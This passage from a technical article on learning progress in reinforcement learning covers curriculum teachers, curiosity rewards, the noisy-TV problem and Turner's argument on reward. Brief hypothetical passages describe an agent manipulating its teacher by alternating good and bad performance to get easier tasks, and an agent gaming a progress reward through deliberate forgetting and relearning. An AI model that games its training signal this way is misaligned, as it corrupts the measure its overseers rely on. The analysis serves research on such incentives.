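# Learning progress as a teacher's signal and as an agent's reward in reinforcement learning

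## Two places where learning progress can enter training

Learning progress is the rate at which a learner is improving. Designers use it in two ways in reinforcement learning. It can guide a teacher, a process outside the learner that chooses or generates training tasks, so that training time goes to tasks on which the learner is currently improving. It can also be part of the reward, the numerical score from which the learner learns by trial and error, so that the learner earns more for actions that are followed by improvement. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to two independent lines of research: Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward a learner for improving its predictions, and a branch of robotics that models children's curiosity.

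The teacher's signal and the agent's reward both use the same measure of learning progress, and they can lead the learner through much the same training experience. They differ in which of the learner's choices they strengthen, and this can affect whether the learner still seeks out chances to learn after training ends.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent is a program that observes the state of an environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores that step. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as one attempt at a maze. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.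 An agent with a discount factor of zero is called myopic because it counts only the immediate reward.

The policy is the agent's trained rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In current systems it is usually a neural network with weights θ, which assigns a probability π<sub>θ</sub>(a | s) to each action a in state s. Training changes θ so that the expected return goes up. Policy-gradient methods do this directly. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest, the agent plays out an episode and the algorithm then raises the probability of actions that led to high returns and lowers the probability of actions that led to low ones, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it. In symbols:

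$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here G<sub>t</sub> is the return from step t onward and α is the size of the update. The gradient of log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action just taken more likely in that state. Murphy lists several quantities that can replace G<sub>t</sub>, most of them less noisy, but the structure stays the same. Only actions that the agent itself took receive credit or blame. The reward enters as a plain number, so the algorithm works the same way whether the reward measures points in a game or something about the agent's own learning.

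### Measuring progress

Let P(m; π) be a measure of how well policy π does on task m, for instance the share of attempts that succeed. Learning progress on that task over the next n updates is then

$$LP(m, \pi_t, n) = P(m; \pi_{t+n}) - P(m; \pi_t)$$

If the agent now solves a maze in 35% of attempts and will solve it in 50% after a thousand more updates, its learning progress over those updates is 0.15. The formula comes from *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026), where n is the number of teacher decisions, each of which may cover many updates. Here n counts updates, so the definition also applies when there is no teacher.

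The definition depends on the later policy, which nobody can observe in advance. Most practical methods therefore use the recent change in performance as a proxy for the future change. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that this proxy is flawed because the scores are noisy and may be stale, past progress describes an earlier version of the learner, and a task on which the agent has never succeeded shows zero progress even if the agent is about to improve with practice.

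What P measures also varies. In much of the curiosity literature, P is the accuracy of a model that the agent uses to predict what it will observe next, and progress is the fall in that model's error. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) describes the usual calculation as a comparison of the model's error before and after an update in the same situation. Other work measures success at the task itself, and researchers often call gains in it competence progress. An agent can make one kind of progress without the other, since it may learn to predict exactly how a ball will bounce without getting any better at catching it.

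The designer must also choose whether to keep the sign of learning progress. If success on the maze falls from 35% to 25%, learning progress is −0.10, while absolute learning progress, the size of the change in either direction, is 0.10. A teacher that uses the absolute value sends the agent back to tasks it is forgetting, but a large value no longer implies that the agent is learning anything new. *Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) criticizes one such teacher because the measure can be high when the agent merely repeats old behaviour in a task it has not met for a while.

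### The two updates

Suppose there are several training tasks, numbered k, and the agent meets task k with probability p(k). When learning progress acts as a curriculum-level signal, it sets these probabilities and leaves the reward alone:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_k p(k)\, \mathbb{E}_k\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad p(k) \propto |LP(k)|, \qquad G_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j r_{t+j}$$

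When it acts as an agent-level signal, the task probabilities can stay as they were, and a progress term joins the reward r with some weight β:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_k p(k)\, \mathbb{E}_k\Big[\sum_t \tilde{G}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \tilde{G}_t = \sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j \big(r_{t+j} + \beta \cdot LP_{t+j}\big)$$

Here γ is the discount factor. The absolute value in the first formula is one common choice among several. In the second, LP has a time index because the designer has to assign each measured improvement to a step of the agent's behaviour. Progress multiplies the gradient of the agent's own choices only in the second formula.

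The experiment by Fournier and colleagues used learning progress only as a curriculum-level signal, with no term for improvement in the agent's reward. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its tip to a target, and the reward was 0 when the tip was close enough and −1 otherwise. The teacher controlled only how close the tip had to be, choosing one of four tolerances at the start of each episode. Every 1,000 steps the researchers tested the agent on ten random targets at each tolerance. The teacher then drew each tolerance with probability proportional to the fourth power of its absolute progress, so a tolerance with twice the progress of another was sixteen times as likely to be chosen. The teacher at first favoured the loose tolerances, then moved to the strict ones after about 150,000 steps, when progress on the loose ones had levelled off. Over ten runs, the agent learned faster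 and ended more accurate than one trained on tolerances drawn at random.

Learning progress can also be the agent's reward, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). Its method rewards an agent according to how much the latest update improved a model that predicts the next observation. A second network estimates what the model's error was before the update. Such a reward is intrinsic, a term that Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reserves for rewards computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. An extrinsic reward comes from the task, like the score in a game.

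A teacher can also be a learner with its own reward. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017), for example, the teacher is a bandit algorithm, a simple method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, and the progress signal is its reward. This reward changes which tasks the teacher prefers but does not change the agent's objective.

*Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020), a standard survey, treats curiosity rewards as a form of curriculum rather than as a separate category, because the reward changes as the agent explores and so leads it through the environment in a useful order. This describes the training data fairly, since a teacher's signal and an agent's reward both change what the agent experiences. It is less helpful for predicting what the trained policy will choose, which depends on whether learning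 progress reinforced the agent's choices or only determined which situations it faced.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

The first update treats p(k) as a set of constants, although the teacher computes them from the agent's own scores, and those scores depend on θ. Writing this dependence out, the expected return across tasks is the sum of p(k; θ) · J<sub>k</sub>(θ), where J<sub>k</sub> is the expected return on task k. Its full gradient has two parts:

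$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_k p(k;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta J_k(\theta) \; + \; \sum_k J_k(\theta)\, \nabla_\theta p(k;\theta)$$

Ordinary training follows the first sum and drops the second, which captures the effect of the agent's present behaviour on its future tasks. This omission comes from how the policy gradient is derived. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard proof, in which the reward and the rules of the environment do not depend on θ and so contribute no gradient. That is true for a fixed environment, but it becomes an approximation once a teacher responds to the agent.

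If two tasks have expected returns of 0.9 and 0.3, the second sum reduces to 0.6 times the gradient of p(1), because the probabilities add up to one. An algorithm that followed this term would reinforce any behaviour that made the teacher assign the easier task more often. With a teacher that uses absolute progress, one such behaviour would be to alternate between doing well and doing badly on the easy task. The agent would be manipulating the teacher to get easy reward, which would probably make it a worse learner. If the objective added up returns over many rounds of training, the same kind of term could also favour behaviour that brought instructive tasks now and higher returns later.

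The gap can affect where training ends up. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies deployed policies that change their own environment. A common remedy is to retrain repeatedly, treating the environment as fixed each time. This may settle on a policy that is optimal for the environment it has produced, but *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a policy can be worse than one that accounts for its own influence. Even if the term is dropped from the gradient, another part of the training system, such as selection among whole agents, could still act on the effect.

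### Two doors

An example shows what each signal reinforces. An agent chooses between two doors. Door 1 gives a reward of 0.9 and no learning progress. Door 2 gives a reward of 0.3, and practice behind it produces 0.8 of learning progress. That progress is measured on separate test tasks, so the reward for Door 2 stays at 0.3.

With task reward alone, door 1 has the higher value, 0.9 against 0.3 for door 2. Adding progress to the reward with β = 1 raises door 2's value to 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, which is above door 1's 0.9. If the agent currently picks each door half the time and a single weight controls the odds, the policy gradient on that weight is 0.25 times the difference in value (door 2 minus door 1). This is −0.15 without the progress term, which pushes the policy towards door 1, and +0.05 with it, which pushes the policy towards door 2.

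Door 2's advantage is temporary because progress shrinks as the agent masters what lies behind it. When progress falls to 0.6, the two doors give equal total reward, and below that the gradient pushes the agent back to door 1. In general, door 2 gives more total reward only while progress exceeds 0.6/β. At β = 0.5 the threshold would be 1.2, which is more progress than door 2 ever offers, so the agent would learn to choose door 1 from the start.

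Now suppose a teacher detects the 0.8 of progress and starts the agent behind door 2. The agent practises there and improves, possibly by as much as before. But because the episode contains no choice of door, the update has no gradient for that choice and reinforces no preference between the doors. The weights that determine the agent's actions behind door 2 change because those actions earn task reward.

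In real networks, the same weights usually serve many situations, and Pappalardo and colleagues stress that an update from one task can alter behaviour on others. Practice behind door 2 might therefore shift the agent's choice of door by accident. But the teacher's signal does not systematically cause such a shift, and if the agent also meets the open choice in other episodes, ordinary reward pushes it towards door 1.

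### A disposition defined by behaviour

A trained policy has a capability-seeking disposition if, with its weights frozen, it tends to give up task reward for situations in which it would learn or gain skill. Freezing the weights separates the policy's behavior from the effects of ongoing training. Situations in which it would learn include those where the agent can pick up information in its memory during an episode, and those of the kind that would improve the policy if training were still running.

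The definition does not refer to inner wants, and it suggests a test. An experimenter freezes the policy and offers it pairs of doors it has never seen, with an observable feature marking the instructive door in each pair. Positions and colours are shuffled so that a habit of going through door 2 cannot pass the test. The experimenter then increases the reward the policy must give up to choose the marked door. A policy that gives up 0.2 of reward for a marked door, but nothing for an otherwise identical door without the mark, has the disposition at that level of sacrifice. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) takes a similarly behavioural approach to incentives. It treats an incentive as present if a behaviour would raise performance, and a learner as pursuing it if the learner performs the behaviour.

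Capability and improvement during training are both easy to mistake for this disposition. A capable agent may perform very well on either option and still always choose the one with the higher reward. Successful training improves performance regardless of what the policy would choose if left to itself.

Exploring to increase the return is harder to distinguish from exploring for the sake of learning. An agent facing several slot machines with unknown odds should spend some early plays on unfamiliar machines, because what it learns can raise its winnings later in the same episode. Murphy describes the formal version, in which the agent's beliefs about the odds become part of the state. A policy that maximises return in this enlarged problem strikes the best balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows. Such an agent gives up reward now only because it expects to earn it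 back within the episode. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can make the information useless for earning reward, for instance by ending the episode directly after the choice. An agent that explored only for the return should then take door 1.

It is unclear whether rewarding progress is necessary or sufficient for a capability-seeking disposition. The door example suggests it might be necessary, since progress weighted the gradient of a choice only when it was part of the reward. But selection among agents also shapes the final weights, training over several trials can make early learning increase later reward, and a policy might come to prefer instructive situations merely because they coincided with reward throughout training. Rewarding progress might not be sufficient, because the preference for door 2 faded as soon as progress fell below 0.6, and even a policy frozen before then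 may have learned only to go through door 2, with no tendency to look for whichever door leads to learning.

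## Agents rewarded for improving their predictions

The first agents with a reward for learning combined a world model, which learned to predict the next observation from the present one and the agent's action, with a controller (in current terms, the policy), which learned by reinforcement what actions to take. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) proposed rewarding the controller whenever the model predicted wrongly. He expected the controller to seek out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model learned from them, its errors and the controller's reward would shrink, and the controller would move on, a stage he called boredom.

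In a second paper from the same year, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that some errors never shrink. Where the world is partly random, the controller goes on collecting reward in situations from which the model learns nothing. He therefore proposed to reward the change in the model's reliability. An additional network, the confidence module C, estimates how large the model's error will be in a given situation x. After each action both networks learn from the outcome, and the controller receives

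$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + C_{\text{before}}(x_t) - C_{\text{after}}(x_t)$$

where r<sup>ext</sup> is the task reward, if there is one. When the estimated error falls from 0.6 to 0.5 the controller earns 0.1, and when the estimate rises the controller loses reward. The controller learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, so it could also learn to head for places where the improvement was still several steps away.

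The test used an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. Random exploration was the only comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of this gain would also have come from rewarding the model's error. Schmidhuber also remarked that the principle would apply wherever a learning system has to select its training examples, which includes the teacher's use of learning progress.

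Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, widened "improvement" to include compression, so a model also improves when it can encode the agent's whole history in fewer bits. Ngo et al. (2013) used the expected improvement of a world model as the reward for a curious agent.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random noise, which is now called the noisy-TV problem. In one version, the agent explores a maze in which one wall is a television showing static. Nothing can predict the next frame of static, so the screen keeps producing large prediction errors and the agent stays in front of it. In another version, the agent has a remote control, and one of its own actions switches on the noise. Prediction error includes both epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty,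 which no amount of data can remove.

Suppose an agent's prediction error on television static is 7 at every visit, while its error on an ordinary wall falls from 7 to 5, 3, 1 and then 0. If the agent is rewarded for error, it receives 7 per visit at the television for as long as training lasts, but only 16 in total at the wall. If it is rewarded for improvement, it receives nothing at the television and 7 in total at the wall, which is the sum of the drops in error.

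This argument assumes that the measured improvement carries over to new observations. Updating the model on one frame of television static moves its prediction towards that frame, so the error on that frame falls, but the next frame is as unpredictable as before. A designer who compares the errors on the same frame before and after the update will therefore record some progress on static. A sound measure needs fresh observations or an average over many of them.

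### Learning Progress Monitoring

The method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, called Learning Progress Monitoring or LPM, measures improvement on observations from which the model has not yet learned. It uses two networks besides the policy. The dynamics model f predicts the next observation o<sub>t+1</sub> from the current observation and action. Its error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

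$$\varepsilon^{(\tau)}_t = \log \mathrm{MSE}\big(o_{t+1},\, f^{(\tau)}(o_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here τ counts the updates of the model. The error model g looks at the same observation and action, and estimates the log error that the dynamics model would have made there before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is the difference:

$$r^i_t = g^{(\tau)}(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon^{(\tau)}_t$$

If the error model's estimate is −1.0 and the actual log error is −1.4, the agent receives a reward of 0.4, equivalent to a fall of about a third in the squared error. Because the reward is based on the logarithm of the error, the agent receives as much for halving a tiny error as for halving a large one.

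At each step the agent acts and observes the result. It stores the transition in a buffer for training the dynamics model, and the size of that model's prediction error in a short queue for training the error model. The intrinsic reward is zero until the queue, which held 100 entries in the maze experiment, is full. After that, the policy learns from the weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward. Both models update together every N steps. The queue then contains errors the dynamics model made before the update, so the error model always learns how well the previous version performed.

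When the agent watches static on the television, the error model learns the average log error. The actual log error varies around that average, so the reward averages about zero over many observations.

It would be simpler to keep a copy of the old dynamics model and run it on each new observation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues against this because a comparison with one particular earlier model can give a negative reward even when the data were informative. The paper's theorem concerns the average. It relates the reward to information gain, which measures how far data D shift a learner's beliefs about the right parameters θ of its model:

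$$r^i \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{IG}, \qquad \mathrm{IG} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big), \qquad c > 0$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the beliefs after and before seeing the data. Under the theorem's assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality shows only that the agent has learned little when the reward is small. A large reward is still compatible with a small gain. The proof also averages over a distribution of possible earlier models, whereas the algorithm has a single earlier model and averages over recent experience. The reward is never negative in the theorem, but it can be negative in the running algorithm when an observation is harder to predict than the error model estimated.

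The first experiment tested the reward without an agent. It had two kinds of transition, built from the handwritten digits in MNIST. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture again, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit between 2 and 9. The LPM reward fell to zero on both after about 150 steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the unlearnable noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps to reach zero and gave the random transition a higher reward in the meantime. EDT, which rewards observations far from those earlier in the episode, gave the random transition a higher reward throughout.

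In the second experiment, agents explored a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. One version of the maze had no noise, one had a wall of flickering pixels, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever the agent stood idle. Over ten runs, LPM agents reached an average of 1,434 places with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, EDT reached the most places, 1,276, and LPM reached about 1,269, calculated from its average of 1,347.6 over the three versions. That average was 7.6% higher than the next-best method's.

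Results on MountainCar, a simple driving task with continuous controls, show more clearly that a noise-resistant method can explore less when there is no noise. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached. Without noise, LPM reached 76.5% of them, fifth among seven methods, while a method that rewards disagreement between several world models reached 91.2%. When the agent could trigger random observations, LPM came first with 67.0% against 61.0%. That lead is based on five runs, and LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

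On Atari video games, the agents also received the game score. LPM came first in four of six comparisons. Noise hardly affected its score, which fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, a method based on a learned distance between states, scored highest on the normal version of Space Invaders but lost its entire score on the noisy one. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that many curiosity methods never score, LPM agents scored within 20 million steps, while random network distillation (RND) needed 50 million. RND rewards inputs on which one network fails to match the output of a second network that is random and fixed, which tends to happen when the inputs are unfamiliar.

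LPM's advantage is mostly in noisy environments. The results support the argument about televisions better than the general claim that rewarding progress makes agents explore more.

### Curiosity-Critic

LPM looks only at the transition that the agent has just experienced. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, object that an update can improve the model there and spoil its predictions elsewhere. Their ideal reward is the total fall in error, after one update, over every transition the agent has met so far:

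$$r_t = \sum_{t' \le t} \Big[ e(s_{t'}, a_{t'} \mid w_t) - e(s_{t'}, a_{t'} \mid w_{t+1}) \Big]$$

Here e is the prediction error on a transition, and w<sub>t</sub> are the world model's weights at step t. Computing this at every step would mean rerunning the model over the agent's entire history.

The total over a whole training run is much simpler. Take a transition with an error of 5 when the agent meets it, and of 3, 2 and 1 after later updates. It contributes (5 − 3) + (3 − 2) + (2 − 1) = 4. The intermediate errors cancel, as the sections of a telescope slide into one another, and the error at the visit minus the error at the end remains. Without discounting, the same is true of every transition:

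$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Big[ e(s_t, a_t \mid w_t) - e(s_t, a_t \mid w_{T+1}) \Big]$$

At each step, an agent can therefore receive the present error minus the final error on the present transition, and the total will equal that of the ideal reward. With discounting, the right-hand side becomes an upper bound, which tightens as the discount factor approaches 1.

The final error is unknown during training, so Bhaskara and Wang estimate it with a critic, a small network that learns to predict the error remaining after each update. For a random transition, the estimate settles at the noise floor, the error that no training can remove, while for a learnable one it falls as the world model improves. The agent's reward is the current error minus the critic's estimate, which is roughly how much the model can still learn about that transition. If the critic underestimates the floor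 for a random transition, the agent keeps revisiting that transition, and each visit gives the critic another example with which to correct its estimate.

Both of Schmidhuber's rewards are special cases of prediction error minus a floor, the lowest error that randomness allows. The error reward sets the floor to zero, which is correct in a world without randomness. The improvement reward, in the one-step form that Bhaskara and Wang use, replaces the floor with the error on the same observation after one update.

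They tested these rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit, for which the noise floor is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary. The world model has to predict the pattern from the row and column of the cell, and its score is its average error on the 450 learnable cells after 35,000 steps. The results are averages over five runs:

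| Reward | Final model error | Time in learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, separate estimate for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.86 | 70.9% |
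| Curiosity-Critic, true noise floor supplied | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor by step 400, long before the world model had learned the patterns. With the network critic, the model's error dropped below 3 at step 13,400. With the one-step improvement reward, this took 34,400 steps, and the model ended up doing worse than with a random walk. This is consistent with the concern about measuring progress on the same frame. Bhaskara and Wang observe that a single update could greatly reduce error in either half of the grid.

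The task was easy for the random walk because the learnable half lies next to the starting cell and no walls stand in the way. Time spent in the learnable half does not by itself explain the ranking. The agent rewarded for visiting rarely visited cells stayed there longer than the random walk did, but its model had more than twice the error, so the order and spread of the visits must also matter. The experiment did not include LPM, and it does not show how the critic would perform with camera images or in a large game.

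### When getting worse pays

The methods also differ in how they count a drop in performance. Suppose an agent's measured performance goes from 0.8 to 0.5 and back to 0.8. Signed progress is −0.3 and then +0.3, which adds up to 0. Positive-only progress counts only the gain, so it adds up to 0.3. Absolute progress counts both changes as positive, so it adds up to 0.6. Over ten such cycles, an agent would collect 3 units of positive-only progress or 6 of absolute progress without ever rising above its starting level.

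Rewards for signed progress telescope, so they sum to the final performance minus the initial performance, whatever happened in between. An agent therefore gains nothing by getting worse and then recovering. With discounting, doing so slightly lowers its return, because the loss comes first. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 0.3 followed one step later by a gain of 0.3 is worth −0.003.

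This protection works only if the agent is penalized whenever the world model's predictions get worse, and a reward based only on the present transition does not ensure that. While the agent is in one room, the model may forget another, and the agent receives no penalty because it is not there to observe the errors. When it returns, it may earn reward for helping the model relearn that room.

Curiosity-Critic has a similar gap, although its starting point is cumulative, because every return to a place counts as a new transition. Suppose the model's error on a learnable cell with a noise floor of zero has fallen to 1. The next visit earns a reward of about 1 if the model retains what it learned, but about 3 if training elsewhere has pushed the error back up to 3. The telescoping sum does not cancel the extra 2 that comes from forgetting. Neither Bhaskara and Wang nor *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports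 an agent that exploited this cycle of forgetting and relearning, and an agent could do so only if its actions affected what the model forgets.

Bhaskara and Wang also set negative rewards to zero before the policy learns from them. They reason that the true error cannot lie below the noise floor, so a negative value must come from a poor estimate. But poor estimates can also make the reward too high, and clipping leaves those errors in place. If the error scatters evenly around the floor, the average reward is zero before clipping and slightly positive after it, so the agent again gets a small reward for watching the noisy television.

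In Schmidhuber's main proposal, the reward is signed progress. In an alternative, a network predicts the average change that learning will cause in the model's output, and the reward is the absolute value of that prediction. Because the averaging comes before the absolute value, random changes in opposite directions largely cancel.

### What the policy retains

When the measure of learning progress works, an agent with any of these rewards seeks out situations it can learn from during training. This doesn't imply that the trained policy tends to seek capabilities once its weights are frozen.

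The reward fades with mastery, as it did behind door 2. In the digit experiment it was gone after 150 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge it declined as exploration levelled off, then jumped when the agent entered a new region at around 20 million steps. Between jumps, the policy learns almost entirely from the task reward, which may weaken any tendency to explore that it learned earlier. A policy frozen just after a jump could therefore behave quite differently from one frozen after a long period without jumps. The reward would persist in an environment where there was always something new to learn.

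The reward also measures progress in prediction, which need not make the agent more skilled. An LPM agent can earn a lot of reward by helping its model learn the texture of a wall. If it later sought out unfamiliar textures, it would be seeking a narrow kind of knowledge, which is quite different from having a general drive to become more capable.

The greatest difficulty is that the policy does not observe what determines its reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that does not depend on the agent's past experience. A progress reward does depend on that experience. The same corridor gives a high reward on the first visits and none on the hundredth, because the weights of the world model have changed. The LPM policy does not receive those weights as input,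 so it can respond only to visible features that have tended to accompany progress.

The limitation applies fully in the grid world, where the policy is a table holding a running average of recent rewards for each cell. On 30% of steps the agent moves at random, and otherwise it moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest average. If the table were frozen, it would only record which cells used to give reward. In a new grid with the learnable cells on the right, the agent would still go left, where it used to find reward.

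A policy that generalises could do better. In an example from Schmidhuber (2010), an agent lives among red boxes, which each contain a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, which contain noise. The controller only needs to learn to open the next unopened red box. This rule leads the agent to boxes it has never seen, and the policy would still follow it after being frozen. The frozen policy might give up some task reward to open a red box, and an observer would reasonably say that it seeks out chances to learn.

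If the experimenter then moves the patterns into the blue boxes, the same policy keeps opening red ones. The red boxes were always the instructive ones during training, so nothing rewarded the policy for distinguishing "red" from "instructive". If the instructive colour had changed from episode to episode, a policy with memory might have learned to open one box of each colour and continue with the more instructive kind, provided the agent's observations revealed which kind that was. So a progress reward seems insufficient without varied training and some way for the policy to recognise where learning is possible. Memory can also support exploration without any progress reward, as in DeepMind's agent AdA.

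### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, a well-known AI safety argument, Alex Turner (2022) also asks whether agents that learn from reward come to pursue it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, though he limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan through a world model.

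He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those. The robot might later discover that the button causes the updates. That discovery would give it no motive to press the button, since thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes. A robot that already pursues clean rooms would even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to stop cleaning.

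One objection is that training selects for high reward and so should select for agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that reach red objects just as strongly as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it as such.

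A large progress term in the training reward is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a drive towards progress. The policy may instead have learned to approach red boxes, new rooms or moving objects. The argument is also compatible with a policy that is indifferent to the reward signal but prefers situations in which it learns, because the updates happened to strengthen a tendency to seek learning itself. That preference would be a capability-seeking disposition, although the agent would not be a reward optimiser in Turner's sense.

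Critics have replied that whether an agent seeks reward depends largely on the algorithm. An agent that imagines possible futures, scores each with an estimate of the reward and acts on the best one is pursuing estimated reward by design. Some also object that older warnings about reward-seeking machines concerned such algorithms, so an argument about policy gradients does not refute them. Others argue that either kind of algorithm may or may not produce a reward-seeker, so the reward is evidence of a policy's goal but not proof.

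LPM's Atari agents learned with PPO, one of the methods Turner names, so his argument applies to them directly. A planning agent with a built-in estimate of learning progress would be different. Even with all its weights frozen, it would keep steering towards places where it predicted progress, although it could no longer learn. It would do this because of how the planner was designed, and training would supply only the predictions.

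In a 2025 note, Turner has since conceded that a language model may pick up thoughts about reward from the text it first trained on, and that later reinforcement may strengthen them. He does not accept that recent models' gaming of tests refutes his original claim. His later post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* explains that the claim was not about specification gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Likewise, an agent that earned an absolute-progress reward by learning to forget and relearn would be gaming the measure, and its behaviour would be poor evidence of a drive to learn.

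In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that keeps learning for as long as it runs, rather than one that runs with frozen weights. One part of it learns from scratch and another supplies innate drives, as he thinks happens in the human brain. He says designers may have to include a curiosity drive, among others, for the system to become generally intelligent at all. The drive need not leave a lasting trace in a fixed policy, because it keeps generating reward throughout the system's life, in competition with whatever else the designers reward.

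None of these experiments froze a trained policy's weights and then gave it a choice between task reward and a chance to learn, so they don't directly show which one such a policy would pick. Schmidhuber measured the accuracy of the world model, as did Bhaskara and Wang, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measured rewards, coverage and game scores.

An experimenter could run the test with marked doors in the LPM maze, training some agents with the progress term and others with task reward alone on a similar mixture of rooms. Each agent would then be frozen and given a choice between a room with a small task reward and a room with unfamiliar but learnable textures. The experimenter would use a copy of the world model that was still learning to confirm which room was instructive. If only the agents trained with the progress term gave up reward for the instructive room, the term would have produced a drive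 that persisted after training. If both groups did, the cause would more likely be the rooms they had trained in.

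## Teachers that choose tasks by learning progress

A teacher guided by learning progress tries different training tasks and records how much its student improves after practising each one. In *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, Graves and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a teacher for networks that predict sequences. These student networks learned by adjusting their weights to give correct answers a higher probability, without taking actions or earning rewards.

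### A bandit as teacher

The teacher was a bandit algorithm called Exp3.S. It keeps a weight w<sub>k</sub> for each of N tasks and chooses task k with probability

$$P(k) = 0.95 \cdot \frac{\exp(w_k)}{\exp(w_1) + \dots + \exp(w_N)} + \frac{0.05}{N}$$

The teacher therefore makes 5% of its choices at random and keeps testing tasks that currently look useless. In each round it draws a task, the student trains on a batch from that task, and the student's progress determines how the task's weight changes. Because the teacher sees a result only for the task it chose, Exp3.S divides the reward by the probability of that choice. A reward of 0.5 on a task with a 10% chance of being chosen counts as 5, which makes up for how rarely the teacher tries it. The algorithm also gives every task a small share of the other tasks' weight, so that a task's weight can recover quickly once the student is ready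 for that task.

The teacher's raw reward is the measured progress divided by the length of the input, since longer inputs take more time to process. The size of this number depends on the measure and changes during training. Graves and colleagues therefore rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1, using the 20th and 80th percentiles of all raw rewards so far, q<sub>lo</sub> and q<sub>hi</sub>:

$$r = \frac{2(\hat r - q_{lo})}{q_{hi} - q_{lo}} - 1$$

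Raw progress below the lower percentile gives a reward of −1, and raw progress above the upper percentile gives 1. If the percentiles are 0.02 and 0.12, raw progress of 0.095 gives a reward of 0.5. The reward therefore measures the latest progress relative to earlier progress in the same run, and a single unusual batch cannot dominate.

The learning-progress reward changes only the teacher's weights. If a researcher recorded the batches the teacher chose and replayed them in the same order to an identical copy of the untrained student, the copy would end up with the same weights as the original student, even though nobody had measured its progress. This would not work for an agent with a curiosity reward, because each update to its policy depends on its progress.

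### What counts as progress

The simplest measure, prediction gain, is the fall in the student's loss on a batch after training on that batch. It has the same weakness as measuring progress on one frame of television static, since a student can improve on a batch without improving on the task. Graves and colleagues worked out the size of the error. For a small training step α, the expected prediction gain is approximately

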